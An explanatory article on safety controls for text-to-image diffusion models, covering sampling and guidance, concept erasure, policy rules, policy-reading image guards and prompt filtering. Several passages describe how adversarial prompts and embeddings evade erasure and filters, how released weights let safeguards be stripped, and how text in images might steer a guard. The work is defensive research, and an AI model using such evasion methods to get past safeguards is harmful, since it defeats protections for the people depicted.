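# Adversarially robust safety controls for text-to-image diffusion models

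## How text-to-image diffusion works and where safety controls act

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes that noise in small steps, each guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 for anyone to download, gained more than 10 million users within two months, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024). People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

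These systems can also produce images their operators don't want to supply, such as sexual images of real people or of children. Companies therefore write a policy that defines which images a system may produce, for whom and in what circumstances, and build safety controls to enforce it. An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to obtain prohibited content despite those controls. A benign prompt is a request that the policy allows, and blocking or altering one counts as over-refusal. How well a control can stop adversarial prompts without affecting benign ones depends a good deal on where in the system it acts.

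### From prompt to picture

When a user requests a picture of a red bicycle against a brick wall, a text encoder, which is a network trained on language, turns the sentence into a prompt embedding, a list of numerical vectors with roughly one for each word or word fragment. The system then works with these vectors instead of the words. Stable Diffusion took its text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

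In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion uses. They wanted to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. Training a strong model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, and most of the bits in a digital image describe detail too fine to notice. So they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into an image. With a shrinking factor of 8, one of several they tried, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the diffusion model works on that grid.

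The network that does this work is the denoiser. To train it, Rombach and colleagues took the latent of a captioned image, mixed in random noise, and had the network predict the noise from the mixture, the step number and the caption's embedding. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. The mixture follows a simple rule:

noisy latent = α × latent + σ × noise, with α² + σ² = 1

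When σ is close to 1, almost nothing of the image remains. The rule can also be inverted, which makes generation possible. Given a prediction of the noise, the clean latent should be about (noisy latent − σ × predicted noise) / α.

To make a new image, the sampler (the program that runs the steps) draws a grid of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, and the sampler uses that prediction to compute a rough guess at the clean latent. The sampler then moves to a slightly less noisy grid consistent with that guess, and the process repeats. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass, so there is no finished image to inspect until decoding is complete.

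The prompt embedding enters at every step through cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent grid supplies a query vector, and each text vector supplies a key and a value. The layer scores the query against all the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the values. A patch of the grid where a wheel is forming would draw mainly on the vector for "bicycle". This link between words and regions matters for concept erasure, changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, sort erasure methods by whether they intervene in the text encoder, in cross-attention or elsewhere in the denoiser. They observe that most of these methods rely on a concept occupying a partly separate region of the model's internal representation.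 If the concept is not separate enough, removing it also damages neighbouring concepts.

Recent models follow the same path with different components. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, a downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, is a "rectified flow transformer". Its network predicts the direction from noise to image, whereas Stable Diffusion's predicts the noise. It also uses a transformer, the architecture familiar from language models, instead of Stable Diffusion's older convolutional U-Net. The loop is the same, and the developer's sample code runs it for 50 steps, though the developer recommends 28 as a reasonable compromise.

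### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the label on a random share of the examples, so that a single network learned to make two predictions, a prompted one and a prompt-free one. (Their own experiments used image categories such as "malamute"; text-to-image systems put a sentence in the same slot.) At each step the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

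guided prediction = prompt-free prediction + s × (prompted prediction − prompt-free prediction)

The number s is the guidance scale. Suppose the latent held only two numbers, with a prompt-free prediction of (0.2, −0.1) and a prompted prediction of (0.5, −0.1). The difference is (0.3, 0). With s = 4, the value in the FLUX.2-dev sample code, the guided prediction is (0.2 + 4 × 0.3, −0.1 + 4 × 0), or (1.4, −0.1). The first number is now well above both predictions, while the second is unchanged because the prompt made no difference to it. Setting s = 1 gives the prompted prediction, and s = 0 ignores the prompt.

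Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) × prompted − w × prompt-free, where w is a weight. The two forms agree when s = 1 + w, so a scale of 4 corresponds to w = 3. Comparing settings between papers therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

The rule works because of Bayes' theorem. The probability of an image given the prompt, divided by its probability without the prompt, is proportional to the probability a classifier would assign to the prompt given the image. With an ideal model, amplifying the difference between the two outputs therefore pushes the latent towards images that clearly match the prompt. This is not guaranteed with a real network because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference need not match any actual classifier. Stronger guidance also makes the images more alike.

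Guidance makes the prompt's influence an explicit quantity at every step, so a safety control can measure, weaken or redirect it. A safeguard that only edits the prompt does not change the prompt-free prediction, which reflects whatever the model learned to draw in general. FLUX.2-dev, however, does not produce the separate predictions during sampling, because Black Forest Labs trained it by guidance distillation, in which the network learns to output the guided prediction in one pass to save computation. A control that needs the difference between the two predictions has to obtain it some other way.

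### Six places for a control

Zhang and colleagues divide safeguards into external ones, which check or correct the prompt before the model receives it, and internal ones, which alter the model's parameters or features. A finer division by where each control acts is more useful, because who can remove a control depends on its location and, above all, on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on a company's servers and users send it requests, while a model with released weights runs wherever someone has copied it.

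| Where the control acts | Example | Who can remove it: hosted model | Who can remove it: released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out pornographic images | The developer, by retraining | Any holder of a copy can add the content back by further training |
| Weights | Safety fine-tuning, concept erasure | The developer | Any holder, by further training |
| Prompt | A check that refuses some requests | The operator of the service | Any holder, by running the model without the check |
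| Prompt embedding | A correction to the vectors before denoising | The operator | Any holder, by omitting the correction or supplying other vectors |
| Denoising steps | A change to the guidance rule | The operator | Any holder, by using an ordinary sampler |
| Finished image | A classifier that withholds some images | The operator | Any holder, by omitting the classifier |

Users of a hosted service cannot remove its safety controls, but they may still evade a control by finding an input that it fails to catch. The same is true for customers of a business that runs downloaded weights on its own servers, because only the business can turn the controls off.

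OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a hosted system with controls at several of these places. OpenAI filtered the training data. A language model checks each request against the policy before generation starts. A separate safety model then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished picture, and can block at either stage. OpenAI does not state in the card whether the generator is a diffusion model, but input and output checks work the same way around any generator. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a card for the successor, Images 2.6.

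The most detailed recent account of safety controls for released weights is Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company filtered nude and pornographic material and known child sexual abuse material out of its training data, then fine-tuned the FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress what remained. It also ships filters for inputs and outputs. As a legal control, the FLUX.2-dev licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and Black Forest Labs reserves the right to contact known deployers at random to check that they comply. The company acknowledges that people can modify these models or run them without safeguards, and that no one can recall every copy once a weakness is discovered.

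Safety in a released model therefore depends mostly on the training data and the weights. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning cut the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The firm Cinder ran the tests with about 3,800 prompts across the models compared, and human labellers judged the results. The tests measured only evasion, not how well the safeguards survive further training by someone who wants to remove them. The company predicts that removal will take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. It may be relevant that, according to VentureBeat, the successor, FLUX 3, launched in July 2026 without downloadable weights, with an open version promised for later in the year.

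A control in the text encoder is easier to remove from a released model than one in the denoiser. The FLUX.2-dev sample code, for example, computes the prompt embedding on a remote server and sends the vectors to a denoiser on the user's machine, which helps people with small graphics cards. The user could instead supply vectors from another encoder. Xie and colleagues favor text-encoder edits partly because they are lightweight and transfer easily between models, and these are real advantages on a hosted service.

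### Conditional and unconditional controls

A conditional control acts depending on the prompt, the image, the user or the policy in force, while an unconditional control is meant to prevent the prohibited content regardless of the input.

Conditional controls contain a gate, a test that decides whether, or how strongly, the safeguard acts. A prompt check is conditional because it refuses some requests and passes others. A classifier on the finished image is also conditional. The wording of the request doesn't affect it, which is an advantage, but it acts on only some images and can misjudge them. Removing a kind of image from the training data involves no gate and is meant to work unconditionally.

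Policies often call for gates because gates can be adjusted for different uses. Black Forest Labs lets developers on its hosted service adjust the gore filter to suit their own risks and legitimate uses, so makers of horror films and children's games can use the same model under different rules. This would be impossible if the model had lost the ability to depict blood. That inflexibility is desirable for material that no user is ever allowed to have.

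A safety control may run on every request and still fail to protect against some inputs. This is easiest to overlook with concept erasure, in which a developer edits the model's weights to suppress a concept. The edited model handles every request, with no visible check that a request passes or fails, but the edit may suppress the concept only when the prompt names it.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, demonstrated this with Erased Stable Diffusion, a 2023 method that fine-tunes the denoiser until a prompt naming the concept no longer produces it. Because the training objective includes the concept's name, they suspected that the suppression depended on the name too. They searched a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which the method had erased Van Gogh's style, looking for embeddings at various distances from the embedding of his name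 that would still produce the style. The erasure worked close to the name, but across most of the rest of the range the edited model produced the style much as the original did. The edit had in effect placed an input filter inside the weights, so it is a conditional control by the definitions above, even though it is always active.

The demonstration consists largely of sample images for one painter in one early model, so it shows that the failure occurs but provides little evidence of how often it occurs in current models. The same reasoning applies to any edit that specifies its target by name.

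Pham and colleagues propose a model edit that does not depend on a prompt. They fine-tune a copy of the model on images of the concept with an empty caption, record how the weights changed, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights. They also give a formal criterion for safety across all inputs up to a given complexity, but concede that no erasure method can guarantee protection against attacks not yet invented. "Unconditional" therefore describes a control's goal, and whether the control meets it has to be tested. One working adversarial prompt is enough to show that it does not.

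Diffusion papers also use "conditional" and "unconditional" in a sense unrelated to safety controls. Most follow Ho and Salimans, who call the denoiser's prediction with the prompt "conditional" and its prediction without the prompt "unconditional". Guided sampling computes both at each step, whether or not the system has any safeguards. Both senses of "unconditional" apply in the work of Pham and colleagues, who fine-tune on the empty caption (unconditional in Ho and Salimans's sense) to get an erasure that ignores the prompt (unconditional in the safety sense). Calling the predictions "prompted" and "prompt-free" distinguishes them from the controls.

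### Why many embeddings lead to one image

Language is part of the explanation. A user can ask for the Eiffel Tower by name, by its place in Paris, by the exhibition it was built for, or in Portuguese. The captions in the training data varied in the same way, and a useful model has to draw the same tower from any of these descriptions. Pham and colleagues describe the result as a many-to-many mapping, in which one prompt leads to many images, depending on the starting noise, and many prompts lead to one kind of image.

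Cross-attention multiplies the embedding by learned matrices and then takes weighted averages, and both operations can discard information. If a layer responded only to the sum of two numbers in the embedding, the inputs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2) would have the same effect. Yet (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a cosine similarity of zero, which means they are unrelated by the standard measure of closeness between embeddings. Real denoisers have many layers and the match is only approximate, but the distance between embeddings is still a poor guide to the difference between the images they produce. In the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, Pham and colleagues found embeddings with widely different similarities to Van Gogh's name that all produced his style, with the effect fading only for the least similar ones.

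A control built around a forbidden word, or around that word's embedding, covers nearby inputs, but adversarial prompts can still produce the prohibited image from other regions of the input space. The defender has to cover every such region because an attacker needs only one that is unprotected. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the defences published up to June 2024 worked to some extent against prompts containing an explicit term, but less well against adversarial prompts that omitted it.

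### Attacker access and the basic measures

The difficulty of that search depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and architecture and can calculate which small changes to an input bring the output closer to the prohibited one. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Releasing the weights gives everyone white-box access, which also lets them feed the denoiser vectors that no typed sentence would produce. A hosted service normally allows only black-box access, and its operator can watch for repeated attempts and suspend accounts. However, Pham and colleagues note that adversarial inputs often transfer between an original model and its edited version, which suggests that attackers could use a public model to find inputs that work on a closely related hosted one.

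The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that yield prohibited content, given a stated judge and number of tries. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI reports results for a fixed set of prompts written to produce violations, with automated labels as the judge. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe image, the controls blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a prohibited image that would have reached the user. The controls blocked 89.1 percent of the prompts for sexual content, and 10.4 percent led to a safe image. For hate, they blocked only 11.9 percent, and 87.7 percent led to a safe image.

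OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not resemble ordinary traffic, so multiplying 1.09 percent by 4 billion images a week would not show how often the safeguards fail in normal use. An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.09 percent chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent, and some prompts would fail every time, but a determined attacker can still have a high chance of success when the rate per attempt is low. OpenAI's figure is not comparable with those of Black Forest Labs, whose tests used different prompts, covered a narrower range of content and relied on human judges.

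Two further measures track a control's unwanted side effects. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean and spread of the resulting features, and computes the distance between the summaries. Lower is better, and a rise after a safety edit suggests that the model's images in general have moved away from the reference set. The CLIP score measures how well an image follows its prompt, using the similarity that the CLIP model computes between the image and the text. Pham and colleagues checked their edited models by the average CLIP similarity on six unrelated subjects, among them Picasso's art, a garbage truck and Brad Pitt. Both measures require an image, and a refused request produces none, so over-refusal must be counted separately on benign prompts.

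## Writing a policy and checking images against it

A policy usually starts as prose, such as "no graphic violence except in news reporting". Before a system can apply it, someone has to decide what counts as graphic, which users and countries the rule covers, what evidence shows that an image is news reporting, and which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Some rules are absolute, with no exceptions, and others depend on context. An absolute rule does not have to be enforced by an unconditional control. For example, a company may forbid sexual images of children absolutely but enforce the ban with a classifier, which is a conditional control and will sometimes miss violations.

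### Triggers, exemptions and missing facts

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, wrote 28 image policies as rules that a computer can execute, and their format is a useful model. Each policy draws on a list of yes-or-no facts about the image. A trigger is a fact that may justify blocking, such as a weapon or a legible licence plate. An exemption is a fact that can excuse a trigger, such as a medical or artistic context. The rule joins these facts with AND, OR and NOT. Slightly shortened, the nudity rule for a general social network runs:

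block if (sexualised minor) OR (sex toys or fetish gear) OR (sexually suggestive act) OR (exposed genitals or nipples AND NOT (art OR cultural or sporting nudity))

The exemption for art is in the same bracket as the trigger it applies to, so it can't apply to anything else. An image passes only if no rule in force blocks it. These two conventions settle most conflicts between rules, because a permission under one rule never cancels a prohibition under another.

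The position of an exemption affects which images a policy allows. In their policy for medical reference works, Song and colleagues let a medical or educational context override the trigger for sexualised minors, which is absolute in every other nudity policy in their catalogue. They define that trigger to include any child nudity, so they presumably wanted to admit paediatric textbooks. But the rule as written would also allow a sexualised image of a child if the system judged the setting to be medical, and users of an image generator can ask for a medical setting. It would be safer to split the trigger into an absolute rule for sexualised images of minors and a context-dependent rule for clinical illustrations.

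Sometimes the system can't determine whether a fact holds. Song and colleagues count an unknown fact as false and describe this as conservative. It is conservative for exemptions, since an unproven medical context then doesn't exempt the image, but it makes triggers more permissive. If the system can't tell whether a person looks under 18, the trigger counts as absent and the rule doesn't fire. Their data contained no undecided facts, so the convention didn't affect their results, but a live service will encounter such cases. For an absolute rule, an unknown trigger should count as true, even though this will cause some over-refusal.

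### Five rules worked through

Every exemption in that catalogue depends on something visible in the image. Many real exceptions depend on facts the image can't show, namely the user's age, where the request was made, its purpose, and whether the person depicted consented. The table lists five rules for a hypothetical hosted service and separates the facts the system can verify from those it can only estimate or take on trust.

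| Rule | Kind | Exception | Facts the system can verify | Facts it estimates or the user asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No sexual image of anyone who is, or looks, under 18 | Absolute | None | None needed | Apparent age in the image (estimate) |
| 2. No nude or sexual image of a real, identifiable person | Absolute | None, because the system cannot verify consent | Whether the user uploaded a photograph | Whether the image shows a real person (estimate); consent (assertion) |
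| 3. No nudity of invented adults | Depends on age and purpose | Users who passed an identity check; medical schools under contract | The identity check; the contract | A typed birth date; a purpose stated in the prompt (assertions) |
| 4. No graphic injury | Depends on the service | Customers registered as news or adult horror services | The customer's registration | A claim that the scene is historical (assertion) |
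| 5. No real person in underwear or swimwear | Depends on place | Countries on the company's approved list | The country on a checked identity document | The country suggested by the network address (estimate) |

Suppose a medical school under contract requests an anatomical drawing of an adult. Rule 3 would normally block the drawing, but the contract allows it as an exception. If the school asks for the same drawing with the face of a named patient, rule 2 blocks it, because the school's exception applies only to rule 3. A horror service's request for a wounded, naked character passes rule 4 but must still satisfy rule 3.

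Suppose an ordinary user writes in the prompt that they are a doctor. The claim may be true, but if the system accepted it without proof, anyone could get an exception by making the same claim, including people writing adversarial prompts. Under Rule 3, the system therefore ignores the claim and refuses some real doctors. The company can reduce this over-refusal by building a way to verify the claim, such as by checking professional registration.

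Consent is harder to check because the person who would have to give it usually takes no part in the request. A consent checkbox records only the user's claim. Rule 2 could have an exception if the service contacted the person depicted, verified their identity and obtained their consent. Without such a process, a consent exception would mainly be a loophole, so the table makes the rule absolute.

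A user's location can be only partly verified. A network address gives a reasonable guess at the country, but a user can route the connection through another country. An identity document is stronger evidence, but it shows where someone is from, not necessarily where they are. The policy should state which evidence of location is acceptable.

### Grok's limits and the EU ban

In January 2026 the social network X limited the images of real people that its chatbot, Grok, would produce, and some of these limits varied by region. According to later press reports, the protection also depended partly on which Grok interface a person used.

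A regional limit is only as reliable as the information about where the user is. Gaps between interfaces are a separate problem, because a rule can be well written and well enforced in one interface and still leave another open. An image policy should name every route to an image, including apps, websites, chatbots and APIs for outside developers. The simplest way to keep these routes consistent is to apply the rule at the generator they share.

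The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to its AI rules, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A company could implement the part about child sexual abuse material with something close to rule 1. The part about intimate imagery needs more interpretation. The company has to use the legal text, not a summary, to determine what makes an image intimate, whether the person must be real and identifiable, what difference consent makes, and whether the duty falls on the developer, the operator or the user. If a legal exception depends on consent and the company can't verify it, the company may prefer to forbid more than the law does. It also has to choose where to apply the ban. Limiting it to users in the EU weakens the rule by making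 it depend on location, while applying it everywhere avoids this problem but refuses some requests that may be lawful elsewhere.

### Why a fixed taxonomy fails

Once a policy is written, a system has to check whether images violate it. The older tool for this is a classifier with a fixed taxonomy, a list of categories chosen before training. People label thousands of images according to one policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. The classifier doesn't take the policy as input, so an operator can't change its decisions by giving it a different policy.

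The operator can make the classifier stricter or more lenient by moving its blocking threshold, but this works only if the new policy ranks images in the same order as the old one. For example, the social network policy of Song and colleagues allows a photograph of a nude classical statue and blocks a product photograph of a sex toy, while their lingerie shop policy does the reverse. A classifier with a single score for sexual content would have to score the toy above the statue for the first policy and below it for the second, so moving the threshold cannot make it enforce both. Separate scores for nudity and sex toys would handle these two images, but the exemption for art would need its own score, as would every other distinction that a future policy might draw.

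A classifier does not help with a category it was not trained to detect. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing image checks on six collections of images, each devoted to one kind of prohibited content. NudeNet, which was designed only to detect nudity, reached 43.8 percent accuracy on the sexual images and zero on the other five collections, which covered weapons, gunmen, smoking, violence and hanging. A company that relied on NudeNet and then added weapons to its policy would need new training images and a new model.

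### Guards that read the policy

The alternative is a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The operator gives it the policy and the image and asks whether the image violates the policy. To change the policy, the operator edits the text. But training such a model as a guard can make it worse at following the policy it is given.

Piao, Yan and colleagues built a test called SafeEditBench to measure this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). They took prohibited images from an existing collection and had an image-editing model change only the offending part, such as turning a weapon into a camera, so that each pair shared the same scene. Human annotators then labelled 62 of these pairs under five policies written by a language model. Policy L1 permits every image in the set, while L5 prohibits 59 percent of them and treats even an embrace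 as a violation. A guard therefore can't do well by recognising the general look of a scene, or by applying common sense where the policy departs from it.

Piao and colleagues trained separate copies of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy each and tested every copy on all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers word for word, with reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that reach the right verdict. The scores are F1, which combines the share of blocked images that were prohibited with the share of all prohibited images that the guard caught. L1 contains no prohibited images, so its column shows accuracy instead.

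| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model fine-tuned on L1 learned to call everything safe, regardless of the policy. This is an extreme case, because every training example had the same answer. Piao and colleagues also report severe drops after training on L5, but their figures are milder. The score on L2 was already poor before training and fell by little more than a point, and the score on L1 fell by about seven. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but the model also learned less about the policy it was trained on.

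QwenGuard-7B, an earlier guard fine-tuned for one taxonomy, gives stronger evidence of overfitting. It scored 84.6 on the benchmark that came with its training data but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench, which another research group built. On BLINK, a general test of visual understanding, it scored 12.1, against 54.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, it answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report. When Piao and colleagues used the same data for reinforcement learning instead, the resulting guard scored 71.8 on the first benchmark, 62.4 on UnsafeBench and 53.6 on BLINK.

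Piao and colleagues' full method, SafeGuard-VL, trains the guard in two stages. The first teaches the guard to describe prohibited content without judging it. Qwen2.5-VL captioned about 100,000 images, typically leaving out the explicit details, and a more permissive model added them while keeping the rest of the wording. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these captions. In the second stage, the guard receives an image and a policy, gives a reasoned verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the label for that policy.

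With both training stages, SafeGuard-VL scored 72.2 on UnsafeBench, up from 41.7 for the untrained model, but its average on four general tests fell from 56.9 to 53.1. The results were much weaker on SafeEditBench, which Piao and colleagues designed to test whether a guard can adapt to unfamiliar policies. The version with only the second stage scored 45.6 overall, below the untrained model's 48.7, and adding edited image pairs to the training data raised the score only to 49.4. Training made the guard considerably better at spotting commonly prohibited content, but these results give little evidence that it follows an unfamiliar policy any better.

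### Judging one image under several policies

An average score can hide this weakness, so Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that pairs the same image with different policies. It covers seven kinds of risk: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside images. For each risk, they wrote three to five policies for particular settings, such as a family service, a newspaper archive or a gaming platform, making 28 policies in total.

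To label the images, three vision-language models answered the yes-or-no questions about triggers and exemptions, and the majority answer was kept. The executable rules then computed whether each policy blocks the image. No annotator judged an image against a policy directly, so when a label changes between two policies, anyone can trace the change to a specific clause. All three models agreed on 97.5 percent of nearly half a million answers, although answers they agree on can still be wrong. People who judged test cases without seeing the labels agreed with them 88 to 90 percent of the time.

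In each test case, the guard receives seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and must decide whether the image violates any of them. The benchmark has 2,000 cases built from only 265 images, 262 of which are prohibited in some cases and permitted in others. Half the cases use 16 policies that also appear in Song and colleagues' training data. The other half, the Shift split, uses 12 policies that they kept out of the training data.

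The Policy Shift Score groups the cases by image and by the kind of risk in question. Within a group, it takes every pair of cases with opposite correct answers and counts the pair only if the guard gets both right:

group score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs with opposite correct answers

Policy Shift Score = average of the group scores

If two policies permit an image and two forbid it, they form four pairs, each with one permitting and one forbidding policy. A guard that judges three of the four cases correctly has an accuracy of 75 percent, but its one mistake affects two pairs, so its Policy Shift Score is 50 percent. A guard that always blocks scores zero because it gets the permitted half of every pair wrong, yet its F1 would be 67 on a test where half the cases are prohibited. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, had results close to this on the 16 familiar policies,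 with an accuracy of 50.0, an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0.

Random guessing would score about 25, since both guesses in a pair are right a quarter of the time. Several specialised guards score far below that. They give the same answer about an image whichever policy they receive, which is what the score is designed to detect.

| Guard | F1, both halves | Policy Shift Score, both halves | Accuracy, held-back policies |
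|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 20.6 | 4.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 50.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second stage only | 51.0 | 4.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 78.3 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| People | 90.1 | not measured | 90.0 |

SafeGuard-VL has a higher F1 score than the untrained model but responds no better to a change of policy, which is consistent with its results on SafeEditBench.

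PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own guard, and they trained it in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on images with full sets of policies, shuffling the order and labels of the policies so that the model had to read them. In the second they used matched pairs, in which the image stays the same while one policy forbids it and another permits it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training adds a penalty for each pair:

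pair penalty = max(0, m − (score under the forbidding policy − score under the permitting policy))

The "score" is how strongly the model leans towards blocking, and m is the minimum gap required in training. If m is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty falls to zero only when changing the policy moves the score by at least m. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2, even though it had trained on the same pairs.

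On the held-back policies, Gemini was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard (78.3 percent against 69.9), but PolicyShiftGuard did better on pairs. The pairs seem to cover those policies unevenly, because nudity, privacy and text each have only one held-back policy, and a category with one policy presumably offers no pairs with opposite answers. PolicyShiftGuard is much faster, at about 0.16 seconds per decision against nearly 6 for Gemini, which matters to a service that checks every image.

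One held-back policy shows how strongly models depend on their usual notion of what is unsafe. The policy, for a bank's identity check, blocks every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card, whereas most privacy policies block images that do. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 4.7 percent of the held-back privacy cases right, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger, newer model from the same family, got 13.3 percent.

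Song and colleagues acknowledge that all 28 policies are in English and follow the same orderly format. A guard that performs well on the benchmark could still misread a company's actual policy, which may be a long legal document with cross-references.

### Adding a category in words

SafeVision, the guard that Xu and colleagues built, lets an operator add a category of prohibited image that the guard never trained on. The operator writes a definition of the category, and a language model turns it into a structured policy entry. The operator then adds a few text-only worked examples, each of which describes an imagined picture, names its category and explains why it belongs there. SafeVision reads the definition and examples along with the real image and returns a category, with an explanation if the operator wants one. This requires no new images or retraining, which is very useful when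 the content is difficult or even illegal to collect.

Xu and colleagues wrote six kinds of question for each of SafeVision's training images, and one kind prepares the model for this. In that kind, they deleted the definition of the image's true category from the policy, so the correct response was to decline to assign that category. A model that had only memorised the categories would get this wrong.

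The SafeVision team tested the model's 8-billion-parameter version on eight categories they considered new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. With four text examples, it performed about as well as the general models GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 and much better than two specialised guards. But the test was easier than it looks, because one of SafeVision's training categories already covered alcohol, drugs and guns, and the definitions of others mentioned bullying and fires. Only gambling and cults look clearly unfamiliar, so the result mostly shows that SafeVision can divide up known categories in a new way. The 2-billion-parameter version did poorly even at this and kept using its training categories.

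On known categories, SafeVision's accuracy was 92.0 and 91.3 percent on two collections that Xu and colleagues assembled, compared with 83.4 and 75.8 percent for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which they did not build, SafeVision led by only about one point, 71.4 to 70.3 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these comparisons are weak evidence about current general models. Song and colleagues did not test SafeVision, so it is unclear how it would respond when two policies disagree about the same image.

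### Adversarial images

None of the three papers reports a test against adversarial images, which are altered or composed so that a guard misclassifies them, in its main experiments. Piao and colleagues mention small adversarial changes as a reason for building SafeEditBench, but their edits remove the prohibited content, whereas an attacker would keep it and try to hide it from the guard.

One of Xu and colleagues' collections comes closer, because some of its images came from prompts that other researchers had written to get past image generators' safeguards. But those prompts were aimed at the generator, and the resulting pictures may be easy for a guard to recognise. When a guard checks only the finished image, the prompt affects the guard's input indirectly, by determining what the picture looks like. An uploaded photograph gives the attacker more direct control over that input.

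A guard that takes its policy as text may also be vulnerable to text inside an image, which it can read and might treat as an instruction. To test for this, researchers would need prohibited images that people had deliberately composed to pass the guard. They would have the guard judge these images under several policies and count the attempts each success took.

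## Detecting and neutralising adversarial prompts

Checking the prompt lets the system act before it generates an image, unlike a guard that checks the finished image against a policy. If a request looks prohibited, the system can refuse it, or change it and generate something permitted.

Refusing a request is more certain than altering it, because a refused request produces no image. A safeguard that alters the request has to detect the problem and then remove it, and it can fail at either step. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, argue that each refusal shows an attacker where the boundary lies and so helps with the next attempt. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, add that some users produce prohibited images through careless wording, and refusal serves them badly. Altering a request has its own drawback, which is that users may not realise the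 system has done it. For an absolute rule, refusal is usually the better choice because a partly successful alteration still violates the rule.

The choice also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose a hypothetical service receives one million requests, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, violate the policy. Its detector blocks 95 percent of the violations and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other 999,000 requests. It blocks 950 violations and 9,990 legitimate requests, and misses 50 violations. Only about 9 percent of the blocked requests are violations.

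Catching every violation would hardly change that proportion. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the number of legitimate requests stopped to 999, about the same as the number of violations. This problem tends to be hard to see in research datasets because adversarial prompts make up so much of them, for example 53 percent of the data that Qi and colleagues collected. The example also favours the detector by treating its 95 percent detection rate as fixed, while real attackers look for prompts that it misses.

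### From word lists to embeddings

The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of forbidden words. Such lists remain common, but Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) report in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* that people can get around them with almost no effort. Word lists also catch innocent requests. For example, the ordinary captions that Qi and colleagues used describe bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and a training exercise for treating gunshot wounds.

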